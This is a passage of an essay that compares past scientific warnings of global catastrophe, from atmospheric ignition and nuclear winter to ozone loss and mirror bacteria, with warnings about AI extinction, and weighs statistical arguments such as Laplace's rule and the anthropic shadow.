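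The rules for scoring past alarms also don't work for warnings of extinction. Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, such a warning could hardly ever count as a false alarm, while in a collection like Rode and Fischbeck's it could never count as a success. A tally of these warnings would depend almost entirely on which rule the counter chose. Better comparisons would be cases in which scientists warned of a global catastrophe and then found a way to check whether they were right.

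## What happened when scientists warned that their own field could cause a catastrophe?

Between 1942 and 2024, scientists and others raised at least ten fears of global disaster that resemble the warnings about AI more closely than alarms about food or medicine do. Calculations refuted two of these fears, and later evidence weakened four. Governments acted in time to prevent one disaster, the destruction of the ozone layer. The other three fears are still unresolved. None of the ten disasters has happened, but this is limited reassurance because the ozone warning was right. The ten are cases people remember rather than a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often such warnings are right.

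### Two fears that physicists could calculate

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, asked whether its heat might set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made nitrogen nuclei hot enough to fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction could spread around the world. This could happen only if each newly heated region gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation.

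Teller and two colleagues wrote up their analysis of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere in 1946, a year after the first test, though physicists had already worked on the question during the war. Where they lacked data, they made the most dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei react about as often as their size allows. Even so, energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 as the air got hotter, but only a bomb far bigger than any then under consideration could have produced such temperatures.

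Accounts conflict on how likely the project's scientists thought it was that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the risk had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, wrote in 1976 that there was never such a figure, because ignition was "simply impossible". AI Impacts notes that Compton never disputed Buck's account. Work on the bomb continued, and the atmosphere did not ignite. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

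In 1946 the Nobel prizewinner Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater atomic bomb test might start fusion in the sea. He worked on high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. His eminence was a poor guide to the risk, because the people who had done the calculations were less worried than he was.

The alarm about particle colliders came from outside physics. In 1999, news reports suggested that a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Another fear was that it might make "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to investigate. They argued that theory alone ruled out any danger. They also used the Moon's survival under constant bombardment by cosmic rays to calculate that the risk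 from strangelets was at most one in 100,000 on cautious assumptions, and at most two in 100 billion on others. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, used the frequency of exploding stars to calculate a limit of two in 100 million.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that CERN's limit wasn't low enough to be called safe. A risk of two in 100 million, multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive, is 120 expected deaths, and nobody would permit an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. AI Impacts reports that the Brookhaven committee first described its limits as "a comfortable margin of error", but in the final version declined to say what risk was acceptable. Brookhaven's collider started up in 2000 without harm. Kent was right that physicists should agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, but his argument gave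 no reason to think the danger was real.

### Nuclear war, with and without a date

In July 1955, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". Eleven people signed it, all but two of them Nobel laureates (McMaster University, *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*). The signatories explained that a bomb exploded near the ground throws radioactive particles into the upper air, and that these sink back over a wide area as deadly dust. They gave no probability or date, and said that none of the experts who had issued such warnings called the worst outcome certain.

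Like the one-sentence AI statement of 2023, the manifesto relied on famous names and called for action without giving a figure. But its signatories did describe how people would die, which other scientists could check. Many researchers now think that famine after a nuclear war would kill more people than fallout. The signatories, who included Bridgman, also reported that "the men who know most are the most gloomy", although the scientists who knew most about the earlier question of igniting the sea had been the least worried.

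The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957. Governments later signed treaties on nuclear testing, the spread of nuclear weapons and the size of arsenals. There has been no nuclear war since, but thousands of warheads remain.

The British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow made a bolder prediction in a 1960 speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, the arms race would accelerate and China and several other states would have bombs within six years. Within ten years at most, some of those bombs would go off. He called this "a certainty" and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

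He was right about China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, but no nuclear weapon had exploded in war or by accident by 1970. The 1963 agreement between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to stop all tests except those underground is a weak defence of his prediction. His defenders can say the agreement meant that his condition never applied, but underground testing continued and the world's stock of warheads nearly doubled during the 1960s, so the danger he described grew and his prediction still failed.

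Snow reasoned that if enough states made enough bombs, some would explode "through accident, or folly, or madness". This is correct over a long enough period, and it gave him good reason to think the danger was serious, but it doesn't justify a deadline of ten years. For an explosion within ten years to be even 95 per cent likely, the risk would have to be about 26 per cent a year. If it were 1 per cent a year, the chance over ten years would be about 10 per cent, and it would take almost three centuries to reach 95 per cent.

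### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA were talking about their own experiments. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but colleagues persuaded him to stop in case the bacteria escaped and spread cancer. New methods soon let scientists combine DNA from almost any two organisms. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many of the people taking up this work were biochemists, who treated microbes like chemical reagents and weren't used to microbiologists' safety measures.

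In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments. The committee gave no probability of harm because it had almost no data. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) says that everyone complied. In February 1975 an international conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the research could resume under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health then made a condition of funding.

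The feared diseases never appeared. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments, many of them inconceivable in 1975, and that no documented harm to public health has resulted. He adds that most scientists now agree with those who had said there was no risk. According to AI Impacts, he said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", but that they had no data at the time and "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach".

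Both parts of that verdict are reasonable. The warning was a poor forecast, but a delay of a few months was justified for research that might have started an epidemic. Berg also said in 2015 that the committee had privately believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk". Scientists can therefore issue a grave public warning while thinking it will most likely prove unfounded, so a signature alone is not good evidence that the signer thought disaster probable.

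Katja Grace, who later ran the AI Impacts surveys, studied the episode for an AI safety institute. She found in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that scientists still disagree about whether Berg's group should have known better at the time. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind. He and two other Nobel laureates voted against the organisers' final document.

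Grace also asked whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real, and concluded that they would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Scientists had developed a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was meant to die outside the laboratory, but it turned out to be hardier than they had believed.

### Smoke from burning cities and burning oil

In December 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues described a new danger of nuclear war, which they called "nuclear winter". Soot from burning cities would rise above the clouds whose rain would otherwise wash it out, and would block sunlight for months. In their main scenario, inland temperatures fell to between 15 and 25 degrees Celsius below zero. In a companion paper, a group of biologists wrote that they could not exclude human extinction, but neither paper gave a probability.

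Sagan's team had used a simple model that left out the oceans, which would keep the land warmer. In 1986 two climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, used a better model, found much milder cooling, and considered extinction extremely unlikely. Since 2007, several groups using modern climate models have again found severe cooling that lasts for years, but researchers at Los Alamos have argued that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

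In January 1991, Sagan and some of his colleagues warned that if Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt the Asian monsoon and ruin harvests. The troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the Gulf by several degrees, but very little of it reached the upper atmosphere, and the predicted disaster in Asia did not happen. Sagan later listed the prediction among his mistakes. The physicist Fred Singer, who had debated him on television, also misjudged the smoke. He had expected it to rise less than a kilometre and wash out within days, but it rose several times as high.

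The oil fires are some evidence against nuclear winter, because they showed that a great deal of smoke can stay low in the atmosphere. But a city might burn much more fiercely, and smoke from large Canadian forest fires reached the stratosphere in 2017.

In 2021, Congress asked for a new assessment of the environmental effects of nuclear war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major gaps in the data at every stage, from the explosions to the effects on society. It singled out the fires and their emissions as especially uncertain, along with the effects on ecosystems and the economy. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. After more than forty years of research, they still can't say how cold it would get after a nuclear war.

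### Machines that copy themselves

Eric Drexler, an engineer who promoted the idea of building things molecule by molecule, warned in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that tiny machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world. If each machine made a copy every 1,000 seconds, one would become about 69 billion within ten hours. In less than two days, he wrote, they would outweigh the Earth. The calculation assumes enough raw material and energy to keep up with the doubling, so it doesn't show what real machines could do. Drexler gave no probability or date for such a catastrophe.

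In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in *Wired* magazine. He repeated a philosopher's estimate that the risk of human extinction, from all causes, was at least 30 per cent. He urged scientists to abandon dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, but no halt followed.

Nobody has built the kind of machine Drexler described, and some chemists doubt that it is possible. In a 2004 paper, Drexler and a co-author argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so nobody would have a practical reason to build any. He still thought that someone might make them deliberately as weapons. There is therefore less reason to fear an accident than there seemed to be in 1986, though no experiment has ruled one out. Joy's article also covered intelligent machines, so a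 sceptic can't count all of it as a failed warning without first settling the argument about AI.

### Ozone, and the world without a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. They did not make CFCs themselves. The gases hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

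Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the cycle many thousands of times.

Chemists could measure these reactions in a laboratory, but they struggled to predict the total damage. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate had fallen to between 2 and 4 per cent. The lower figure was a reasonable ground for less concern, but in 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The models had left out how reactions on icy clouds make chlorine far more destructive there.

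The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production under the Montreal Protocol, and later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. Chlorine in the stratosphere has been falling since the 1990s, and scientists expect most of the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about mid-century.

In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, 17 per cent of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet light more than doubled in the populated middle latitudes. People would have suffered far more skin cancer and crops would probably have been harmed, but the simulation did not show human extinction.

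The ozone warning was about a real danger that was averted, not a false alarm. Scientists had measured the reactions, watched the ozone disappear and seen chlorine decline after the treaty, so they didn't have to infer the danger from how worried everyone was. The least certain part of the simulation is its economics. As sunburn and crop losses got worse, governments would surely have restricted CFCs before 2065, even if they had ignored Molina and Rowland. But CFCs can stay in the air for decades, so much of the damage would have been unavoidable by then. The treaty certainly prevented serious harm, though perhaps not as much as the simulation suggests.

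### Was the millennium bug a false alarm?

To save memory, programmers used to store years as two digits, so many computers would have treated the year 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s engineers warned that banks, power stations and other essential systems might fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and the day passed with only minor problems. *On AI Doom*, written by a blogger, puts the cost of the repairs at $300–600 billion, without citing a source, and says that much of the public came to think of the fault as a hoax.

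We can't tell from a quiet New Year's Day who was right. The chance of a quiet day might have been 90 per cent if the danger was grave and the repairs were thorough, and it would have been nearly 100 per cent if the danger was always slight. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.9, which should hardly change anyone's opinion.

The sceptics' better argument is that countries that spent much less on repairs, such as Italy and Russia, got through the day almost as smoothly. If failures had been likely to bring down whole economies, these countries should have had serious trouble. But they used software that foreign companies had already fixed, and many of their services depended less on computers. The comparison suggests that some of the money was wasted, but it can't show how much.

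Engineers also tested systems by setting their clocks forward, and many programs failed. They were therefore right that computers would break down without repairs, and the failures they warned of were averted. Forecasts of social collapse in popular books at the time went much further, but testing one program at a time could not show whether its failure would spread.

A harmless outcome after a warning about AI would be similarly hard to interpret. The best way to find out whether a precaution was needed is to remove it gradually and see what happens, but nobody would try this with a precaution against extinction. Biologists did it with recombinant DNA when they relaxed the rules over the years, which is how we know that the danger was small rather than averted by the rules.

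### The warning about mirror bacteria

The most recent of the ten warnings is about mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many of the molecules of life have two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. In December 2024, 38 scientists (the number given in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in the journal *Science* against using such molecules to build a whole mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either.

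The group did not give a probability of catastrophe. It described the technology as "at least a decade away" and published a 299-page technical report with the warning, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. There are also reasons to doubt the danger. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. British government advisers have pointed out that its reversed structure might make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

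This warning has two advantages over the AI extinction statement of 2023. The scientists who issued it published their reasoning, so other biologists can look for mistakes. Several of them had also regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own research, and changed their minds after studying the danger. Scientists rarely argue against their own ambitions unless they find the evidence persuasive. The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

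Agreement among most scientists may not be enough to prevent the creation of mirror life, however. Some laboratories have said they want to build a mirror cell, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a report from the research organisation RAND. The RAND researchers want governments to act before anyone succeeds, because containment might become impossible as soon as one experiment works. If governments prevent that experiment, nobody will learn whether the warning was right.

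### The verdicts, and which of them people dispute

| Warning | Probability or date given | What people did | Verdict | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere, 1942 | Under 3 in a million, or none | Calculated the risk and went ahead | Refuted by calculation | Hardly |
| Collider disaster, 1999 | At most 1 in 100,000, or far less | Reviewed safety and went ahead | Refuted by calculation | Only the acceptable risk |
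| Snow on nuclear explosions, 1960 | Certain within ten years, without a test agreement | Banned most kinds of test in 1963 | Weakened by later evidence | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None | Paused, then set rules | Weakened by later evidence | Only whether the fear was reasonable |
| Kuwait oil fires, 1991 | Within the year | Put out the fires | Weakened by later evidence | Hardly |
| Self-copying machines, 1986 and 2000 | None for this danger alone | Very little | Weakened by later evidence | Yes |
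| CFCs and ozone, 1974 | Estimates of damage that kept changing | Phased out the gases | Averted by action | Only how much harm |
| Extinction through nuclear war, 1955 | None | Signed treaties, kept the weapons | Still open | Yes |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | None | Did more research | Still open | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | At least a decade away | Called for a ban | Still open | Somewhat |

The warning about nuclear war is the hardest to judge. *On AI Doom* credits the treaties on nuclear weapons, which would mean the 1955 manifesto warned of a catastrophe that was then averted. Others would credit the fear of retaliation, or luck. Each explanation is consistent with seven decades without a nuclear war, and the danger remains. A nuclear war might also be terrible without causing extinction. In that case the signatories would have been right to call for action but wrong about the worst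 outcome, as Sagan's critics say he was about nuclear winter.

### How AI compares

Physicists could settle the fears about the atmosphere and colliders because they already had well-tested theories. When they disagreed about an assumption, they could calculate how much difference it made. A good theory can also support a warning, as the chemistry of chlorine did for ozone. But that theory left out the effect of icy clouds over Antarctica, so caution is warranted even when experts have a theory. AI researchers have no such theory for extinction, since Chan and colleagues' model covers only the speed of progress. In this respect AI most resembles recombinant DNA in 1974, when biologists had plausible stories about danger and very little data. They got their data within a few years by doing the experiments under controlled conditions. AI researchers can also run experiments on the systems they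 have, but they could not safely study a system too capable for anyone to control.

Insiders have disagreed in most of these cases, so their disagreement about AI is weak evidence of who is right. Watson and his allies were right that the fear of recombinant DNA was exaggerated, but makers of CFCs were wrong to think the same about ozone. Near-agreement has usually come only after calculation or strong evidence, as it did with atmospheric ignition and later with ozone. Mirror bacteria are an exception so far, perhaps because building them offers little money or prestige. With AI, the two sides have far more to gain or lose, and neither has a calculation that the other accepts.

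Work paused across a whole field in only one of the ten cases, recombinant DNA. Scientists needed only a few months to organise a conference, and most of the researchers depended on public funding agencies that could enforce the conference's rules. Berg writes that the issue was over before a lasting opposition could form. In 2004 he doubted that the same approach would succeed in disputes involving economic self-interest, which AI has a great deal of. AI researchers have never agreed on a field-wide pause, although thousands of people asked for one in 2023. Commercial pressure isn't the only obstacle. In the search for extraterrestrial life, some scientists have argued since about 2005 that sending messages into space could attract hostile aliens, but AI Impacts reports that their colleagues have never agreed to stop.

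Compton said he would have abandoned the bomb if the risk of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, even though he feared that Germany might win the war. The median AI researcher in 2024 put the risk of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent, about 33,000 times Compton's limit. Yet most AI researchers have carried on working. Some may believe that the benefits justify the risk, or that other people would build the technology anyway. Others may not take their own estimates as seriously as Compton took his, which would make those estimates weaker evidence of danger than they appear.

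## Can a past without extinction count against a warning of extinction?

Sceptics often argue that people have predicted doom many times and it has never come, so warnings about AI deserve little belief. Westenberg writes in *Everything is (going to be) awesome* that pessimists have "the best narratives and the worst track record", though her subject is economic collapse rather than extinction. LeCun has compared the fear of AI to old fears about coffee.

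The argument is strongest when it is about why people warn. If they predict catastrophe because change frightens them or because alarm attracts attention, they will do so whether or not there is any danger, like the mechanic who warned three quarters of the owners whose gearboxes were sound. Their warnings would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a reader should keep the estimate she had before she heard them. That estimate should be low, because humanity has survived every technology so far. A sceptic who argues like this can accept that extinction is possible and still ask for evidence of danger besides the fact that clever people are worried.

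### The coffeepocalypse

In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a crude version of this argument after reading an online thread about the history of coffee. According to the thread, people once feared coffee and we now know it is safe, so AI will be safe too. Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and compared it to reasoning that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. But intelligent people kept making the argument to him, so he looked for a charitable reading.

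People who cite past false alarms may only want to teach humility, since others have been sure of a danger and wrong. Alexander thinks this achieves very little, because a single counterexample refutes only people who claim complete certainty, and few do. Somebody wins the lottery, but a person who buys a ticket can still be confident of losing. He admits that his own side argues the same way. He once liked Stuart Russell's story that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That story is no better as evidence for superintelligence than the coffee example is as evidence against it.

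The coffee scare could also stand for a long list of panics the listener already knows about, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But the listener also knows of dangers that people ignored for too long, including tobacco and leaded petrol. A sceptic would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done so or could. Mazur's study of 31 alarms is a start, but it doesn't help the sceptic, because he judged 18 of them true.

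Alexander finally suggests that coffee is one small piece of evidence among many, like the quality of Russia's tanks in an argument that Russia will win its war in Ukraine. The strength of such evidence depends on how the speaker found it. If war has a hundred important aspects, Russia is bound to be ahead in some, so someone who looks for a Russian advantage and finds one has shown almost nothing. A Russian advantage in an aspect picked at random would count for a little. People who bring up coffee have usually searched history for a silly panic, so finding one also shows almost nothing.

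Alexander's readers defended the argument better than he did. One suggested that people are applying a rule of thumb that most threats come to nothing when the person describing them would gain from being believed. The rule works well against salesmen, and it gives us a reason to discount what company leaders say about AI, but not researchers' anonymous answers.

Another reader discussed the similar habit of answering complaints about today's youth with an ancient Greek complaint that sounds just the same. (The usual quotation is a fake, as others pointed out.) If old people have said the same thing in every century, their complaint is evidence about old people, and we need some other way to judge the young. This is the best defence of the coffee argument, because it explains how a history of groundless warnings could make a new one worthless. But it works only if people warn of extinction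 about equally often in every period and about every technology, and they don't, since few inventors have ever said that their own invention might kill everyone.

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, Collins and Collins look for patterns that separate accurate predictions of doom from inaccurate ones. That is the right approach, but one of their marks of a legitimate concern is that it has a solution people can act on, which is a poor test of whether a danger exists. A large asteroid heading for Earth would have been just as deadly before anyone knew how to deflect it.

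Coffee is also an awkward example for the sceptic, because kings and queens feared that coffee houses would foster revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them.

### What a clean record is worth

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for events that have had many chances to happen and never have. If every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first chance, then after *n* chances without the event, the probability that it happens at the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). After 10 chances, that is 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. After 100, it is 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent.

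To see why, suppose the chance of a hit is a secret number drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each case, another number is drawn the same way, and the case is a hit if that number is lower than the secret one. After ten misses, the secret number is the lowest of the 11 drawn so far. The next number is equally likely to fall in any of the 12 places in the new order, and it is a hit only if it is the lowest, so its chance of being a hit is 1 in 12. If *h* of the *n* earlier cases were hits, the formula becomes (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

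The rule's result for AI depends on the reference class. The table puts AI warnings in four classes and counts a warning as a hit only if the disaster it predicted happened. The total for the first class is invented.

| Reference class | Hits | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All prophecies of doom, supposing there have been 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate apocalypses whose dates have passed | 0 of 48 | 2% |
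| Warnings of global disaster, mostly from scientists | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Insiders' warnings about their own field | 0 of 4 | 17% |

Four of the ten warnings of global disaster in the previous section came from insiders. They were about the ignition of the atmosphere, recombinant DNA, self-copying machines and mirror bacteria.

None of the classes contains a warning that came true, so the rule's answers differ by a factor of more than 150 only because the classes differ in size. Narrowing the class to warnings more like those about AI leaves fewer cases, which moves the answer back towards 1 in 2, the rule's answer when there are no cases at all. The 17 per cent is therefore not evidence that insiders are right one time in six. Nobody believes that the first person ever to predict the end of the world had an even chance of being right. A reader who started at 1 per cent, and held that view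 as firmly as if she had already seen 98 failures, would fall only to 0.9 per cent after ten more.

The figures also depend on how the cases are counted. If the question were whether the danger was real, the ozone layer would count as a hit, and the third figure would double to 17 per cent. Leaving out the three unresolved fears would instead raise it to 11 per cent. A preacher who announces the end of the world every year for 40 years could count as 40 failures or as one.

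Laplace's rule also assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of a hit, like repeated flips of one bent coin. Warnings differ too much for this assumption to hold. For example, the calculation that ruled out igniting the atmosphere is no evidence about whether people can control machines cleverer than themselves.

Like the failed climate predictions, the record is more useful for ruling out high success rates than low ones. If each of ten independent warnings had a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, we would survive all ten 35 per cent of the time, so our survival is only weak evidence against an estimate like Hinton's. Someone who started out evenly split between a 10 per cent risk per warning and no risk would now favour no risk by about three to one.

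### When the danger grows

Even a long run of safe outcomes can mislead if the danger grows each time. Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a doctor whose patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine, so the doctor warns him about larger doses. If some dose is harmful, a cautious doctor will be wrong several times before he is right, and by then the patient may have stopped listening.

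We can use a numerical example to test how good a reason the patient has to ignore further warnings. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no dose up to 1,000 mg is fatal, and that otherwise the fatal dose is equally likely to be any of the ten steps from 100 mg to 1,000 mg. The first dose then carries a 5 per cent risk. After four false alarms, the chance that every dose up to 1,000 mg is safe has risen to 62.5 per cent, so the patient is right to be more confident in the drug. But the risk of the fifth dose is 6.25 per cent, higher than that of the first.

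AI resembles the drug more than it resembles Laplace's coin, because companies keep building more capable systems. GPT-4 killed nobody, which is some evidence that AI is safe in general, but it doesn't show that the next system will be as safe. But a person could also use Alexander's argument to excuse any number of failed warnings. The argument protects the doctor only if he has said roughly which doses worry him. If he objects just as strongly to every dose, his objections are no evidence that any particular dose is dangerous.

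### Nobody records an extinction

If some earlier disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect, because the way we get evidence limits what evidence we can see. *We live in the luckiest timeline* concludes that survival gives us "basically zero insight" into the probability of such disasters, and *We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* says people wear "alive-tinted glasses". If this is right, sceptics cannot use the past at all as evidence against a warning of extinction.

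The academic version comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. They write P for the probability that some catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, occurs in a given period, and Q for the probability that humans survive it. Among worlds that still have observers, the share with an eruption in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In an example from Ćirković and his co-authors, the probability of an eruption, P, is 0.5, and the probability that people survive one, Q, is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of these. They also survive on the 500 planets without one. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, therefore have an eruption in their history. The true rate is 5.5 times the rate survivors see. As Q approaches zero, so does the share of inhabited planets with an eruption in their history, however common eruptions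 are. For events certain to kill everyone, they conclude, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived billions of years of cosmic rays. One fear about colliders was vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a new state and destroy everything nearby. Ćirković and colleagues reply that no observer could find vacuum decay in their own past, so its absence from ours should not reassure us.

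Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow makes no difference. He accepts that survivors see fewer eruptions than the true rate implies, but points out that a long survival is itself evidence that the true rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out. Someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should think that it rarely lands heads, and someone whose ancestors went 1,000 generations without a fatal eruption should likewise think that fatal eruptions are rare.

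A numerical example makes the cancellation easier to believe. The people of an imaginary planet have survived for 22 generations and recorded two eruptions, each of which had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. We can compare the hypothesis that eruptions strike half of all generations with the hypothesis that they strike 1 in 11.

- Among planets whose people survive, a record of exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as common if the true rate is one half. This is the effect that Ćirković and his co-authors describe.
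- If the rate is one half, people survive for 22 generations about twice in a million times. If it is 1 in 11, they survive about 15 per cent of the time. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by nearly 79,000 to 1.

The combined evidence favours the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1. The 5.5-fold correction is for predicting what survivors will see when the rate is known, but a historian has to infer the rate from what she sees. Thomas calls confusing the two a form of base-rate neglect.

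Thomas's opponents can say that survivors could not have found anything but a past without extinction. Thomas answers with a thought experiment. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so no selection effect applies to her. She studies the Earth's history and concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack has the same information, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither of them can learn anything about volcanoes from that difference, so Jack should agree with her.

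This seems right to me as a matter of ordinary evidence, though it depends on a disputed question in philosophy.

Some philosophers think we should reason as if we did not yet know which person we were, and then treat our own existence as evidence. On some versions of that view, the number of people who will ever live affects even how confident we should be that a coin will land heads. Thomas thinks we should match our beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations despite such puzzles, but he acknowledges that this is contentious. Turchin, who defends a modified form of the shadow argument, holds that the counterarguments weaken it but do not completely disprove it.

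Thomas's conclusion is reassuring about natural dangers. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 7 in 100,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have lasted this long only about once in a million times. But AI has existed for hardly any of those years, so surviving them is little evidence about its dangers. Ćirković and colleagues also say that we can generally learn little from deep history about dangers of human origin. The sceptic may count our survival as evidence only about volcanoes, asteroids and the technologies we have already used.

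### Near misses and smaller disasters

Records of disasters that people survived can help us estimate the risk of human extinction, even though no such extinction is on record. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases. They can extend that pattern to impacts larger than any observed, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. They can also check the pattern against craters on other bodies, where an impact would have killed nobody. The geological record also contains near misses. One theory is that the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago reduced humanity to about 1,000 people.

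Near misses in the nuclear age are harder to interpret, because we have to guess how close each one came to war. *Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, describes a woman who would have given many of these incidents a 25 per cent chance of ending in war, until she noticed how the risk accumulates. If there were ten such incidents, the chance of getting through all of them without war would be less than 6 per cent. Either we have been very lucky or 25 per cent is too high. Selection can't explain much of that luck, because a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors to record it. This helps the sceptic somewhat, since the absence of war is evidence that the typical near miss was less dangerous than it looked. But an incident with a 2 per cent chance of war is still alarming, and ten of them would pass without war about 82 per cent of the time.

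Small AI accidents could help estimate the risk of much larger ones, as small asteroid impacts do, if their severity followed a regular pattern. Astronomers can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because the same physics governs both. Nobody knows whether small and large AI accidents are related in a similar way. LeCun's view that recent security incidents were engineering failures implies that engineers can fix the causes before anything much worse happens. A worried researcher might reply that a far more capable system would fail in ways that today's systems can't. If accidents became rarer as engineers learned from them, that would support LeCun's view, but it could not rule out the worried researcher's.

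### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use numerical estimates of extinction risk. If they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, a reader would want to see their evidence before accepting the number. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

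One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that no set of similar cases, or "reference class", is perfect. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on the data they choose, and political forecasters face harder choices. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

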